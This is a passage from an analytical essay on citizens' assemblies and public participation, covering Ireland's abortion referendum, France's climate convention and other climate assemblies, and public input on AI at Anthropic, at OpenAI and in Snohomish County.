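De Londras, a leading campaigner for repeal, accepts that the assembly persuaded politicians, but she does not think this reflects well on them. Women and activists had been describing the harm done by the amendment since 1983. In her view, politicians learned nothing new from the assembly and listened only because a formal body had repeated the message in calmer language. She is criticising how politicians behaved, which does not weaken the evidence that the assembly influenced them. The assembly mattered more if politicians would not act on the testimony of the people affected.

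Politicians can also use an assembly to avoid responsibility. They can refer an awkward question to it, wait for the answer and then do nothing.

### The recommendations that got no answer

The same assembly then considered climate change, the ageing population, how the state holds referendums, and fixed-term parliaments. Its work on climate change also led to a special parliamentary committee and influenced government policy. The government had a duty to respond on the other three topics, but by mid-2019 it had not responded on any of them, according to Climate Home News' *Ireland’s world-leading citizens’ climate assembly*. In late 2020 Walsh found that it had still not responded on referendums or fixed-term parliaments.

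The government faced no obvious penalty for its silence. How strongly members supported a proposal also made little difference. Eighty per cent wanted to lower the voting age to 16, and 69 per cent wanted citizens to be able to trigger constitutional referendums. Their vote on fixed-term parliaments was 36 for change and 35 against.

This comparison holds much constant, including the chair, the selection method and the government that received most of the results. The time given to each topic differed, however. Abortion had five weekends, ageing had two and the other two neglected topics had one each, according to Carnegie UK's *Deliberative Case Study Citizens Assembly of Ireland* (2026). The larger difference was political, because abortion had a mass movement behind it, and Zappone, whose vote the government needed, insisted on a special committee to take the recommendations forward. Fixed-term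 parliaments probably reached the agenda through the Independent Alliance, another group the government relied on, but the topic did not get a government response.

Walsh traced all 28 constitutional changes that the Convention and the assembly recommended. Only three, on same-sex marriage, blasphemy and abortion, led to an amendment. In each case, pressure for reform already existed and the change did not reduce the government's power. Citizen-triggered referendums, which both bodies recommended, would have reduced it. The government did hold a referendum on one proposal that had little public demand, to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates, and 73 per cent of voters rejected it.

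### The defeats of March 2024

A later assembly, on gender equality, made 45 recommendations. One was to replace a constitutional provision on women's duties in the home with an obligation on the state to take reasonable measures to support care at home and in the wider community. A parliamentary committee proposed similarly strong wording. The government instead asked voters to approve a clause under which the state would only "strive to support" care within families. In a second referendum on the same day, it proposed extending the constitution's protection of the family to "other durable relationships". Voters rejected both amendments, with 73 per cent against the care amendment and 67 per cent against the family amendment, according to *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland* (Glennon, 2024).

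These defeats show that an assembly's involvement does not guarantee public support, although the assembly's own proposal on care was never put to voters. The change of wording cannot fully explain the defeats, because politicians had also weakened the abortion proposals and that referendum passed easily. Glennon emphasises that voters in 2018 knew what law would follow a Yes vote, whereas in 2024 the government did not explain what extra support carers would get or what counted as a durable relationship.

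### The women the law affected

Women who had faced the ban took part in the assembly mainly as witnesses. According to Side's *‘Changed Utterly’* (2022), the organisers included personal testimony only because the members insisted on it. Six women told their stories in anonymous, edited recordings, and for the sake of balance only three of them had had abortions. The recordings averaged eight and a half minutes and totalled 51 minutes, about 1 per cent of what Laffoy described as 80 hours of active participation. None of the six could answer questions from the members, although the experts did.

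About half of the members were women, and some may have had abortions, but they were there to represent the public. The rule against campaigners excluded any woman whose experience had led her to campaign. Anyone could send a written submission, but Side cites a study of more than 1,000 submissions which found that they had "remarkably little impact" on the proceedings. According to Side, the parliamentary committee relied almost entirely on experts, although it also heard from a group representing people who had ended pregnancies for medical reasons.

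Affected women seem to have had more influence outside these institutions. In RTÉ's exit poll, 43 per cent of voters said personal stories in the media had influenced their vote, and 34 per cent mentioned the experiences of people they knew. Many women had spoken publicly for years before the assembly met, and their campaign helped create the pressure that led to it.

Asylum seekers, undocumented workers and other migrants who needed official permission to leave Ireland and return had less opportunity to be heard. According to Side, none of the six recordings came from a woman in this position. The grounds for abortion that politicians removed from the assembly's proposals may matter most to these women, because anyone who cannot get an abortion in Ireland after 12 weeks may still have to travel abroad.

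## France's climate convention and five other climate assemblies

Ireland's assembly on abortion gave politicians a handful of recommendations about one law, and a referendum decided the question. Climate assemblies usually produce dozens of recommendations on transport, housing, food and energy, for governments that already have climate policies of their own, so it is much harder to tell which recommendations changed what the government did. In France, 150 randomly chosen citizens proposed 149 measures in 2020, and estimates of the share the government carried out range from a tenth to more than two-thirds.

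### The yellow vests and the promise of "no filter"

The yellow vest movement began as a protest against a rise in fuel taxes meant to reduce emissions. It came to stand for a wider divide between citizens and the Parisian elite, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2020). President Emmanuel Macron responded with a national consultation, which many considered a failure, and in April 2019 he announced a citizens' assembly on the climate.

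The Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat met over seven weekends between October 2019 and June 2020. Its remit was to find ways to cut French greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, who were among the roughly 30 researchers allowed to observe the process, put its cost at €6.7 million in *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (2022). The members took the carbon tax, which had set off the protests, off their agenda.

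Macron promised to submit the results "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or for adoption by decree. *Re-imagining the Making of Climate Law and Policy in Citizens’ Assemblies* (Duvic-Paoli, 2022) describes how the meaning of this phrase shifted during the convention. In January 2020 Macron told the members that he would pass on precise legal texts unchanged if they were constitutional, but that other people would have to work out the details of a mere idea. In June he rejected three of the 149 measures. By December he was arguing that ignoring a proposal would be filtering but that discussing it and setting it aside for valid reasons would not, a definition that would have allowed him to reject every proposal without breaking his promise.

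Duvic-Paoli, a legal scholar who helped answer the members' factual questions, thinks the promise was impossible to keep literally, because parliament has a constitutional right to debate and amend bills. Macron could still have sent parliament the whole package. The members could not force him to, because no French law governed citizens' assemblies and the convention's effect depended on the president's will, according to Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law.

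Macron's preference for precise texts made legal help valuable. The members chose the ideas, and groups of lawyers and technical experts helped turn them into detailed proposals. This raises the worry that the advisers wrote the policy. Giraudet and colleagues concluded that the organisers, especially the governance committee, strongly influenced how members approached the subject, but that members remained free to choose and were able, for example, to drop the carbon tax.

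However, members worked in five groups, on food, housing, work, consumption and transport, so only a minority worked on each proposal. Duvic-Paoli reports that the full convention debated each group's drafts late and only a little. The 149 measures were therefore less of a joint product than they appear from the final votes.

The members also turned down a referendum on their whole report. They asked for votes only on two changes to the constitution and on a new crime of ecocide, or severe destruction of the environment. Public Deliberation's *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate* argues that committing from the start to a referendum on the full report could have prevented the cherry-picking that followed. A referendum would have taken the decision away from ministers, but voters might have rejected the report, and Giraudet and colleagues found that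 the convention had won little support among the wider public.

### What happened to four proposals

The government used the report as the basis for the Climate and Resilience Law, which parliament adopted in July 2021. One of the most famous proposals, set out in Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat's *Limiter les effets néfastes du transport aérien*, was to end domestic flights by 2025 on routes where the train takes less than four hours. The law reduced the limit to two and a half hours. That mostly ruled out flights between Paris and cities such as Nantes, Lyon and Bordeaux, but spared those to Marseille, which is about three hours away by train, according to AFP's *French short-haul flight ban comes into force* (2023).

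The decree that put the ban into effect in May 2023 narrowed it further. According to a European Commission decision, the ban exempted connecting flights and applied only if direct trains ran several times a day and allowed travellers more than eight hours at their destination. It was to last three years. Macron called the ban a "kept promise", but The Connexion's *Is France really respecting the ban on short domestic flights* noted that the exceptions left few flights affected. According to AFP, airlines were already complying before the decree appeared.

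A recommendation to limit building on undeveloped land fared better. The law commits France to building over such land at half the rate of the previous ten years, and to ending the net loss of it by 2050. *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making* (Pfeffer, 2026), a dissertation on climate assemblies, includes interviews with people who followed the policy closely. One said the recommendation had turned a long-lost battle between ministries into a victory, and another said it had strengthened the government against mayors and businesses.

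The convention wanted ecocide to be a crime, but the government made it a *délit*, a less serious category of offence. A ministry source told Natura Sciences, a French environmental news site, that the government had been open about its disagreement. The government also planned a constitutional reform but later abandoned it.

The members wanted to ban billboards in public spaces. The government said it would ban outdoor panels larger than 10.5 square metres, require illuminated advertisements to be switched off between 1 and 6 a.m., and give mayors the state's powers to regulate the rest. The convention's own website reviews each measure and lists the advertising proposals as partially implemented (Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, 2021).

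Members defended their work while the government drafted the law. They met officials regularly and attended consultations with outside groups, but Duvic-Paoli reports that they were unprepared for lobbying and complained of being one voice among more powerful ones. A spokesperson for one of their working groups told a committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that the bill weakened their recommendations. A petition to "save the convention" attracted more than 500,000 signatures, according to the German broadcaster DW.

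### Five counts of the same convention

DW also estimated how many proposals had reached the government's bill in early 2021, before parliament debated it. *What went wrong with the French climate convention*, a repost of the Public Deliberation essay, sorted the recommendations into accepted, modified and rejected. In *What to learn from three French Citizens' Assemblies*, the activists Bourdeaud and Ollivier looked for proposals that the government had effectively implemented. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025) examined the longer-term record in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate*, a briefing from the Knowledge Network on Climate Assemblies (KNOCA). Pfeffer and eight colleagues counted only the recommendations that had changed a decision, in an article included in the dissertation.

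| Source | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DW | Proposals in the 2021 bill | About 40% |
| *What went wrong with the French climate convention* | Accepted unchanged; accepted with changes; rejected | 10%; 37%; 53% |
| Bourdeaud and Ollivier | Effectively implemented | 15 proposals |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | Implemented; implemented in modified form | 20%; 51% |
| Pfeffer and colleagues | Changed a political decision | 48 recommendations (33%) |

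Some of the spread comes from timing, since a bill can change in parliament and ministries can act on a proposal years later. More of it comes from how researchers count proposals that the government altered. A researcher who counts only measures adopted as the members wrote them would leave out the limit on domestic flights, while one who also counts modified measures would include it. Modified measures account for 51 of the 71 percentage points in the KNOCA briefing, and the category can include anything from a proposal with a small correction to a ban with most of its content removed.

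The KNOCA figures of 20 and 51 per cent are adoption rates, which indicate whether the government kept Macron's promise. Pfeffer and colleagues tried to measure the convention's causal impact, so their 33 per cent excludes any measure that the government would have taken at the same time anyway.

The 38-point difference between 71 and 33 per cent does not measure the share of proposals that would have gone ahead without the convention. Pfeffer and colleagues excluded recommendations for which the evidence was unclear, and they stopped following each assembly one to three years after it ended, whereas the KNOCA briefing appeared five years after the French report.

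The KNOCA briefing also contains some evidence that the convention had influence. Averchenkova and colleagues found that several recommendations were not part of the established political debate before the convention. They also found that the government preferred incentives to regulation, which is a form of cherry-picking, and responded more to detailed recommendations. The lawyers may therefore have increased the convention's influence by helping to make its recommendations detailed, although the detailed proposals may also have been more modest.

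### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Pfeffer and colleagues compared the French convention with national assemblies in Germany, Austria, Scotland and the United Kingdom, and with one in the city-state of Berlin. They used 410 documents, 56 expert interviews and 20 survey responses. The article reports 488 recommendations, but its counts by level of ambition add up to 490, a total that also appears in the dissertation.

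Two researchers compared each recommendation with government policy at the start of the assembly, then looked for later decisions on the same subject, such as laws, cabinet decisions or administrative orders. They or their colleagues asked insiders, including officials who had worked on the policy, whether the decision would have been the same without the assembly. The researchers then considered whether all this evidence was more likely if the recommendation had changed the decision or if it had not. If the evidence clearly favoured one explanation, they classified the recommendation accordingly. Otherwise they recorded "high uncertainty", as they did for 62 recommendations, or 13 per cent.

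Suppose an assembly recommends banning gas boilers in new homes, and the government announces a ban a year later. The researchers would count this as impact if nobody in government had discussed the idea before and a credible official confirmed that it came from the assembly. They would record no impact if ministers had decided on the ban before the assembly met, or if the only evidence was a press release thanking the citizens. Their test is therefore stricter than the one in Stava and Thogmartin's study of US environmental reviews, which relied on agencies to say when comments had changed their plans.

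The test is less strict about timing. A recommendation counts if, without it, the decision would not have happened when it did. Bringing a law forward by several years is therefore an impact, even if the law would have passed eventually.

| Assembly | Set up by | Purpose | Recommendations that changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2019–20 | Government | Propose laws and regulations | 48 (33%) |
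| United Kingdom, 2020 | Parliament | Help parliament hold the government to account | 0 |
| Scotland, 2020–21 | Parliament and government | Inform government decisions | 0 |
| Germany, 2021 | Civil society | Influence the next coalition agreement | 0 |
| Austria, 2022 | Citizens and government | Inform government decisions | 1 (1%) |
| Berlin, 2022 | Citizens and government | Inform a policy review and build public support | 2 (4%) |

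Across the six assemblies, 67 per cent of the recommendations went further than government policy and 27 per cent were roughly level with it, so a lack of ambition does not explain the lack of impact outside France. The recommendations ranged from renovating every home in Austria by 2030 to telling Scots about the benefits of living more locally. Only one, the German assembly's rejection of carbon capture and storage, was less ambitious than existing policy. For the remaining 6 per cent, the researchers lacked data or could not apply the measure.

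The remit probably explains some of this ambition, because people who are asked for solutions to climate change are unlikely to suggest doing less about it. Finland's assembly, which had to evaluate the government's proposals instead of writing its own, was reportedly less ambitious.

### How recommendations had an impact, or failed to

The researchers used two categories for recommendations without impact and six for those with it. A recommendation could fall into more than one.

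| Category | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| No uptake | The government or parliament ignored or rejected it | 284 |
| No addition | The decision already existed or would have been the same anyway | 211 |
| Enriching | It added substance to an existing or planned policy | 29 |
| Fortifying | It encouraged policymakers in what they already wanted, or sped up their plans | 29 |
| Innovating | It led to the adoption of an idea policymakers had not seriously considered | 8 |
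| Political | It allowed a decision that a conflict had been blocking | 7 |
| Shifting | It made policymakers change their position | 0 |
| Inhibiting | It made policymakers abandon a plan | 0 |

Recommendations in the "no addition" category are the most likely to inflate an adoption rate. Berlin's government said it had fully or partly taken up 43 of its assembly's 47 recommendations, but Pfeffer and colleagues found that two had changed anything. In Britain, the government's ten-point environmental plan of 2020 included a rapid end to sales of new petrol and diesel cars, which the assembly had also favoured. Duvic-Paoli observes that British decision-makers stressed such overlaps but did not cite the assembly's recommendations as the reason for new policies.

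Where recommendations had an effect, they mostly helped policies that already had support inside government. Enriching and fortifying account for 58 of the 73 effects in the table. An official at France's ecology ministry said that the convention's backing had greatly sped up several proposals, some of them older ideas, and had enabled the ministry to win arguments with the economy ministry that it would probably have lost otherwise. Vrydagh described something similar in Brussels, where a citizens' panel helped officials defend a transport plan against its opponents.

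No recommendation in any of the six cases stopped a government's plan. *Citizens’ Assemblies Can Lead to More Ambitious Climate Policy Decisions*, an earlier conference abstract by Pfeffer and Newig from the same project, lists "stopping plans" among the effects, but the later article gives no example. One reason may be that the assemblies were asked to propose measures, not to review the government's own. Even so, the lack of such an effect is a serious limitation for affected people, who often want to prevent something. The residents of East Vincent, for instance, wanted to stop a planned data centre.

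The French figure warrants caution. When the evidence was mixed, the researchers counted the government's having based a law on the recommendations as a point in favour of impact. This is reasonable, but it made a finding of impact easier to reach in France than elsewhere. Some of the people they interviewed also had a stake in the answer. Ecology ministry officials had used the convention against their rivals, and members of its governance committee had helped to run it. However, the interviewers thought that the experts spoke openly, with very few exceptions.

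The study may also miss influence that did not come from a specific recommendation. Ireland's climate assembly, which was not among the six, made proposals too vague to trace, but a parliamentary committee credited it with giving climate policy a "new impetus" by showing that citizens wanted more action. This effect is hard to verify because the prime minister had called the country a "laggard" on climate before the assembly reported. The study covers only decisions, so a policy could count as an impact even if it was never carried out or hardly reduced emissions.

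### Why France was different

Pfeffer and colleagues attribute the difference to political leadership and the power leaders delegated. Macron had publicly committed to the members' proposals and told his government to draft a law based on them. Because of this commitment, journalists, campaigners and opposition parties watched more closely as ministers began to weaken the proposals. In the interviews, officials said they used this pressure in negotiations between ministries.

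None of the other assemblies had a sponsor who was both committed and powerful enough to act. A civil-society group organised Germany's shortly before an election and could not get a firm commitment from the politicians who would form the next government. Parliamentary committees commissioned Britain's with little involvement from ministers. In Austria, a coalition of conservatives and Greens set up the assembly, but the conservatives came to see it as a Green project and called it unrepresentative. Berlin's Green climate minister promised to "comply or explain", a form of duty to respond, but used the assembly mainly to pressure coalition partners. The Berlin assembly's recommendations also had to compete with advice from experts and interest groups consulted at the same time.

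Scotland's assembly suggests that running an assembly well is not enough to change policy. It had a sophisticated design and a formal commission from the government, but parliament had initiated it, and some people in government regarded it as an imposition. *Can climate assemblies lead to more ambitious climate policy* (Einhauser, 2025), a study of the Scottish case from the same project, likewise found no effect on policy decisions. Einhauser attributes this mainly to insufficient support from the commissioning body, though the poor quality of some recommendations may have contributed.

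Six cases cannot establish that leadership was the cause, because France also differed in its legal support, its budget and the protests that came before. Pfeffer and Newig list a "high willingness of adoption from the outset" among the conditions that helped the French convention. If Macron was already inclined to act, that may explain both why he gave the convention so much power and why he adopted some of its proposals. The researchers partly addressed this problem by excluding measures that would have happened anyway, but their method can't show what a similar promise would achieve if a reluctant leader made it.

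All the French recommendations had the same president behind them, so leadership also cannot explain why two-thirds had no clear impact. The interviewees most often blamed opposition from interest groups, ministries and members of parliament. One said that a recommendation's fate depended solely on whether the opposition was "sufficiently violent and strong enough for us to drop" it. Others mentioned conflicts with European law or the constitution, vague wording, and costs the convention's members had not considered. Some thought the convention had heard too little from businesses, which gave opponents a respectable reason to object.

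### Window-dressing and the case for assemblies beyond policy

Pfeffer and colleagues found strong evidence for critics' claim that assemblies are for show, including official replies that presented existing policies as responses to the citizens. They add that governments may not have planned this. A minister may start with good intentions but fail to persuade the cabinet, and officials still have to write a reply.

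Defenders of climate assemblies argue that immediate policy change is too narrow a test. CAST's *Using citizens' assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a research summary from a British centre that studies climate change and society, reports that national climate assemblies have so far had limited influence on policy, but that taking part can increase people's knowledge of climate change and encourage them to live more sustainably. Mellier and Tilikete's *Understanding the Impact of the French Climate Citizens' Convention* also looks beyond individual measures to the convention's effects on institutions and the people who work in them.

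The benefits to members are probably real, but they can't justify a national assembly by themselves. The French convention cost about €45,000 per member, which is a lot to spend on teaching 150 people about the climate. To be justified, an assembly must have effects beyond its members. Pfeffer describes one in France, where the yellow vests had forced the government to defend a fuel tax, and two years later it had to defend its failure to adopt much more disruptive climate measures.

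That is a remarkable change in public debate, but the public had not necessarily adopted the members' views. Giraudet and colleagues describe members and the wider public as sceptical of each other, and report that members tended to see the public as a possible obstacle to a coherent set of measures. Many of the government's critics may have objected only to a broken promise.

According to Pfeffer, public anger about diluted proposals pressured the government to adopt more of them, but it also convinced many people that the convention had failed. The convention therefore drew the most public discontent of the six assemblies, even though it had by far the most influence. Macron still went on to promote and use citizens' assemblies.

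## Public input on AI so far: company surveys, user protest and a county assembly

AI companies have also asked the public for advice, but less often than governments have. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023) draws on interviews with nine people who had worked on public participation in commercial AI labs and three outside experts. The interviewees said labs involved the public occasionally and without common standards. Participation took a lot of time and money, managers had other priorities, and commercial secrecy restricted what staff could do. Organisers often felt cut off from the teams that built the products, which must have made it harder for their findings to influence decisions.

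The institute also found that participation is difficult to organise for a system with no clear use. A hospital that buys software for booking appointments can consult its patients and receptionists. The developer of a chatbot can't list the affected people in the same way, because the same model may be used to write contracts, teach children or commit fraud. Twelve interviews are a small sample, and practice may have changed since 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI have each described an attempt at public participation in some detail.

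### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, let members of the public write the rules for an experimental model. It normally trained its models to follow a constitution, a list of principles that the company had chosen. For the experiment it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that develops ways for the public to shape AI.

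In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe recruiting a sample of 1,002 American adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because pilots that included them had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

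The researchers started the process with 21 statements, seven of which came from ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution. They removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant statements, which left 275. They considered "The AI should report illegal activity" irrelevant because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was a sensible technical judgement, but it meant participants could influence how the model answered and not what Anthropic built it to do.

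The researchers chose among the remaining statements by looking for agreement across opinion groups. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. For each statement, the researchers estimated the chance that a member of each group would agree, then multiplied the two figures. A statement with 86 per cent support in both groups scores 0.86 × 0.86, or about 0.74. One with 100 per cent support in one group and 72 per cent in the other has the same average support but scores only 0.72. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so only the first would have entered the constitution. This method prevents a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also tends to discard the subjects on which people disagree most.

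The researchers took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They thought training was more likely to work with a document of similar length, and the match also made the two constitutions easier to compare.

They then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's. The public's model was less biased on nine social dimensions, and the two performed equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. When users raised contentious topics, the public's model tended to reframe them positively instead of refusing to answer.

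The second model allowed a direct comparison, which most studies of participation lack. The public's text clearly changed the test model, but whether the model did what the public wanted is less clear, because the researchers had no direct measure of how closely a model followed its constitution.

Little of this reached the models that people use. CIP called the experiment a success and hoped that such processes would be "incorporated into foundation models as well". Anthropic reported in its documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, that it had added one principle from the research, to encourage respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long explanation of how Claude should act and why, so it is hard to tell whether any of the participants' ideas survive. Anthropic decided what to keep both times, and the 1,002 participants had no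 way to object.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, consulted the public about its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. It was already using these rules at the time. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom could read English and roughly a third of whom lived in the United States.

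Each participant reviewed between five and 20 requests to a chatbot, on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers. They ranked four possible responses to each request and explained their choices, but did not comment on the Model Spec itself. OpenAI then instructed a reasoning model to rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and compared the two sets of rankings.

On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure may exaggerate how far people agreed with the rules, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, and its rankings may have matched the participants' partly for that reason. OpenAI also acknowledges that the Model Spec is too open to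 interpretation for anyone to apply it with complete objectivity.

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a reasoning model suggested new wording and tested whether it would bring the rankings closer to the participants' own. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as the value participants would place on recognising indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views.

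OpenAI staff then adopted some of the proposals, deferred others and set aside the rest "based on principle or feasibility". The reviewers considered whether a more permissive rule could allow mass manipulation, whether a model could reliably judge a user's intent, and whether the change was practical.

Some of these reasons are persuasive. A participant who sees one request for a political message may prefer the most helpful response, while the company has to consider what would happen if someone requested a million such messages. But the survey is partly at fault, because it showed people individual responses without asking them to weigh one principle against another. A citizens' assembly gives its members more context and more time to deliberate, which OpenAI concedes people would need.

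The survey's effect is also uncertain. The reviewers took account of changes already under way to OpenAI's products and models, so the company might have made some of the adopted changes without the survey. Vrydagh faced the same problem with the Brussels transport plan.

The public had less chance of changing the most important rules. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt proposals about rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. At the top are rules that users and developers cannot override, such as those meant to prevent catastrophic harm. Lower down are defaults, such as tone, that users can often change.

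OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published in March, confirms that the company still has the final say. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from a broad range of departments approve the final text. Revisions regularly come from public feedback, as well as from problems that staff notice, new safety policies and new products. OpenAI says it is investing in methods like the 2025 survey, but the article doesn't describe a second round.

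It also separates the Model Spec from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers the risks of frontier capabilities and the safeguards they require. Like the Anthropic experiment, the survey dealt only with the behaviour of a model that people could already use or soon would. Neither company asked its participants whether, when or to whom it should release a model.

### Opinion research without participation

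Anthropic has since asked many more people what they think of AI. In November and December 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for a series called Anthropic Public Record. Anthropic (2026) reports that 64 per cent were worried about job losses, the most common fear in every state, and that 71 per cent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI.

The survey is opinion research rather than participation. Respondents could choose from 17 hopes and 20 harms that it listed, but they could not question an expert, discuss the options with one another or draft a rule, and nobody had promised to act on their answers. But it was large and included people who never use AI, so in that respect it represents the public better than the OpenAI exercise does.

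The published results closest to a view on releasing models come from a question about how to ensure that AI benefits humanity. Twenty-seven per cent of respondents put slowing AI development for safety among their top three choices, and 44 per cent chose prioritising safety over growth. A company can't tell from these answers whether a particular model is safe enough to release, or which safeguards would satisfy respondents.

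Anthropic says the direction of AI "should not be set only by the companies building it". It describes its proposals for mandatory safety testing and for government power to block dangerous deployments as relevant to the survey's findings, but does not claim that the survey led to these proposals.

Only 15 per cent of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, the lowest share for any institution in the survey. Forty-three per cent trusted independent experts. The low trust in companies is a problem for exercises like the two above, in which a company chose the questions, interpreted the answers and decided which to follow.

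### The return of GPT-4o

Users who had not been invited to comment got a faster result. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed several older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Many people liked GPT-4o's warmer style or had built their work around the model. They protested on social media, and some threatened to cancel their subscriptions. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Plus subscribers would be able to use GPT-4o again. Within a week it was back for paying customers, but people on the free plan did not regain access.

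There is strong evidence that the protest caused OpenAI to restore the model, because the company had already withdrawn it and reversed that decision within days, while publicly acknowledging the complaints. The evidence for the survey's effect is weaker, because nobody outside the company can tell which changes to the Model Spec would have happened without it.

The protesters also had leverage that the survey's participants lacked, because they could stop paying and could spoil the launch of an important product. Their demand was simple and fairly easy to meet, since GPT-4o already existed and OpenAI only had to offer it again. A survey participant who wanted different rules on political content had to rely on a researcher to write a proposal and on staff to approve it.

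This leverage did not last. In late January 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, reporting that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Users protested again, but OpenAI retired the model on 13 February. The first protest had therefore won paying customers about six more months with it. OpenAI also said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had influenced the personality of its newer models. This may be the more lasting effect, though it is the company's own account.

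Unlike the surveys, the protest affected who could use a model. But it is a poor guide to what would happen if people wanted a company to withhold one. Paying customers wanted GPT-4o back, and OpenAI could keep their money by restoring it. People who fear losing their jobs to AI, or who receive fraudulent messages written by a chatbot, may have no subscription to cancel. People whom GPT-4o had served badly also had little reason to campaign for its return.

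### The assembly in Snohomish County

Snohomish County, a part of the Seattle metropolitan area with more than 870,000 residents, tried a citizens' assembly on its own use of AI. Organisers say the idea came from press reports that officials in nearby cities had used ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. But The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026) dates the county council's 3–1 vote for the assembly to July 2025, a month before those reports appeared, so the council may already have been interested.

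Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, ran the assembly with money from five foundations. It posted 15,000 invitations and recruited 40 people, a figure given in both the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's announcement of a later discussion, *Assembling in the Age of AI*. But Greene Barrett's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that 32 people came on the first day and 29 took part in the final decisions. Members received $500 for about 40 hours of work over three weekends in May and June 2026.

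Assembly members soon learned that the county was already using AI. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that they were surprised by the list of uses, which included licence plate readers and a tool that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. One member wondered why they were there at all. Another, Hillary Moralez, had hoped to "basically just stop everything" but came to see that as impossible.

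Some members also found the remit too narrow. Jessica Rhodes complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations on the subject in their spare time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to attach them to the report as an appendix. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, said the group had to focus on its assigned question and on what the county controls directly. The point about county control is the weaker of the two, since many local governments control where data centres can be built.

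No county employee addressed the assembly. The county executive's office kept staff away to protect the independence of the process, although Nate Nehring, a councilmember who sponsored the assembly, had suggested sending people from the IT department. So members wrote rules for officials without hearing how those officials worked, and voted on whether AI should replace county employees without hearing from them.

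Members voted anonymously, and 35 recommendations received the 80 per cent support needed to pass. The table gives some of the results that KNKX and Greene Barrett report.

| Recommendation | Support |
|---|---|
| Use AI only when it is the best solution to a problem | 100% |
| Have an employee check any algorithm's decision that harms a resident, and offer an appeal | Over 95% |
| Tell residents immediately when they are communicating with an AI system | Over 95% |
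| Audit AI systems at intervals that depend on their risk | Over 95% |
| Create an oversight board of experts, residents and county employees | At least 80% |
| Give residents legal recourse if their data leaks | At least 80% |
| Use AI to help employees, not to replace a whole department or class of jobs | 79% (failed) |

If all 29 members voted, the proposal on jobs received 23 votes and needed 24. The final report still includes it, in a separate list of ideas with "broad support". The high threshold helps the assembly present a united position to the council, but here one vote kept a protection for employees out of the main recommendations.

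These rules would apply to the county as a buyer and user of AI. The county could refuse a tool that failed an audit, and a supplier that wanted its business would have a reason to improve. But a single county is a small customer for a frontier model developer, and the assembly's remit did not cover which models such a company releases.

The council kept the final decision. *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for more public participation, says the council had agreed in advance to receive the proposals and respond to them. The Herald expected the council to hold public hearings and then explain which proposals it would and would not implement, and why. This commitment is close to the duty to respond in a US environmental review, but it is a political promise.

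Assembly members presented their report on 8 July 2026. The council recognised their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*), but recognition does not oblige it to adopt anything. New America's announcement of the November discussion, which featured two council members, lists no county rule resulting from the recommendations.

One of those two, Jared Mead, said the council probably could not adopt everything but that he hoped to pass as much as possible. He said it would be a disappointment if the council filed the recommendations away (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies*). Mead is a Democrat and Nehring a Republican, so the assembly has sponsors in both parties, though they still need their colleagues' votes.

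If the council does act, a notice that identifies a chatbot would be weak evidence of the assembly's influence, because it is cheap and uncontroversial and the county might have introduced one anyway. An independent oversight board, or a right for residents to take action over leaked data, would be stronger evidence because either would cost the county money and limit its freedom. Youngblood told Greene Barrett that the proposals were practical and did not involve creating a new department, but the board would still be a new body with a continuing role in the county's decisions. It would also let residents check whether officials were following the other recommendations after the assembly ended.

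## How a frontier model release is decided: Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

The county assembly and the company surveys all dealt with models that someone had already decided to release. The public usually learns little about how release decisions are made, but Anthropic has published a good deal about one. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, and withdrew it three days later after an order from the US government. Much of the detail comes from Anthropic's own documents, and so reflects how the company chose to present the decision.

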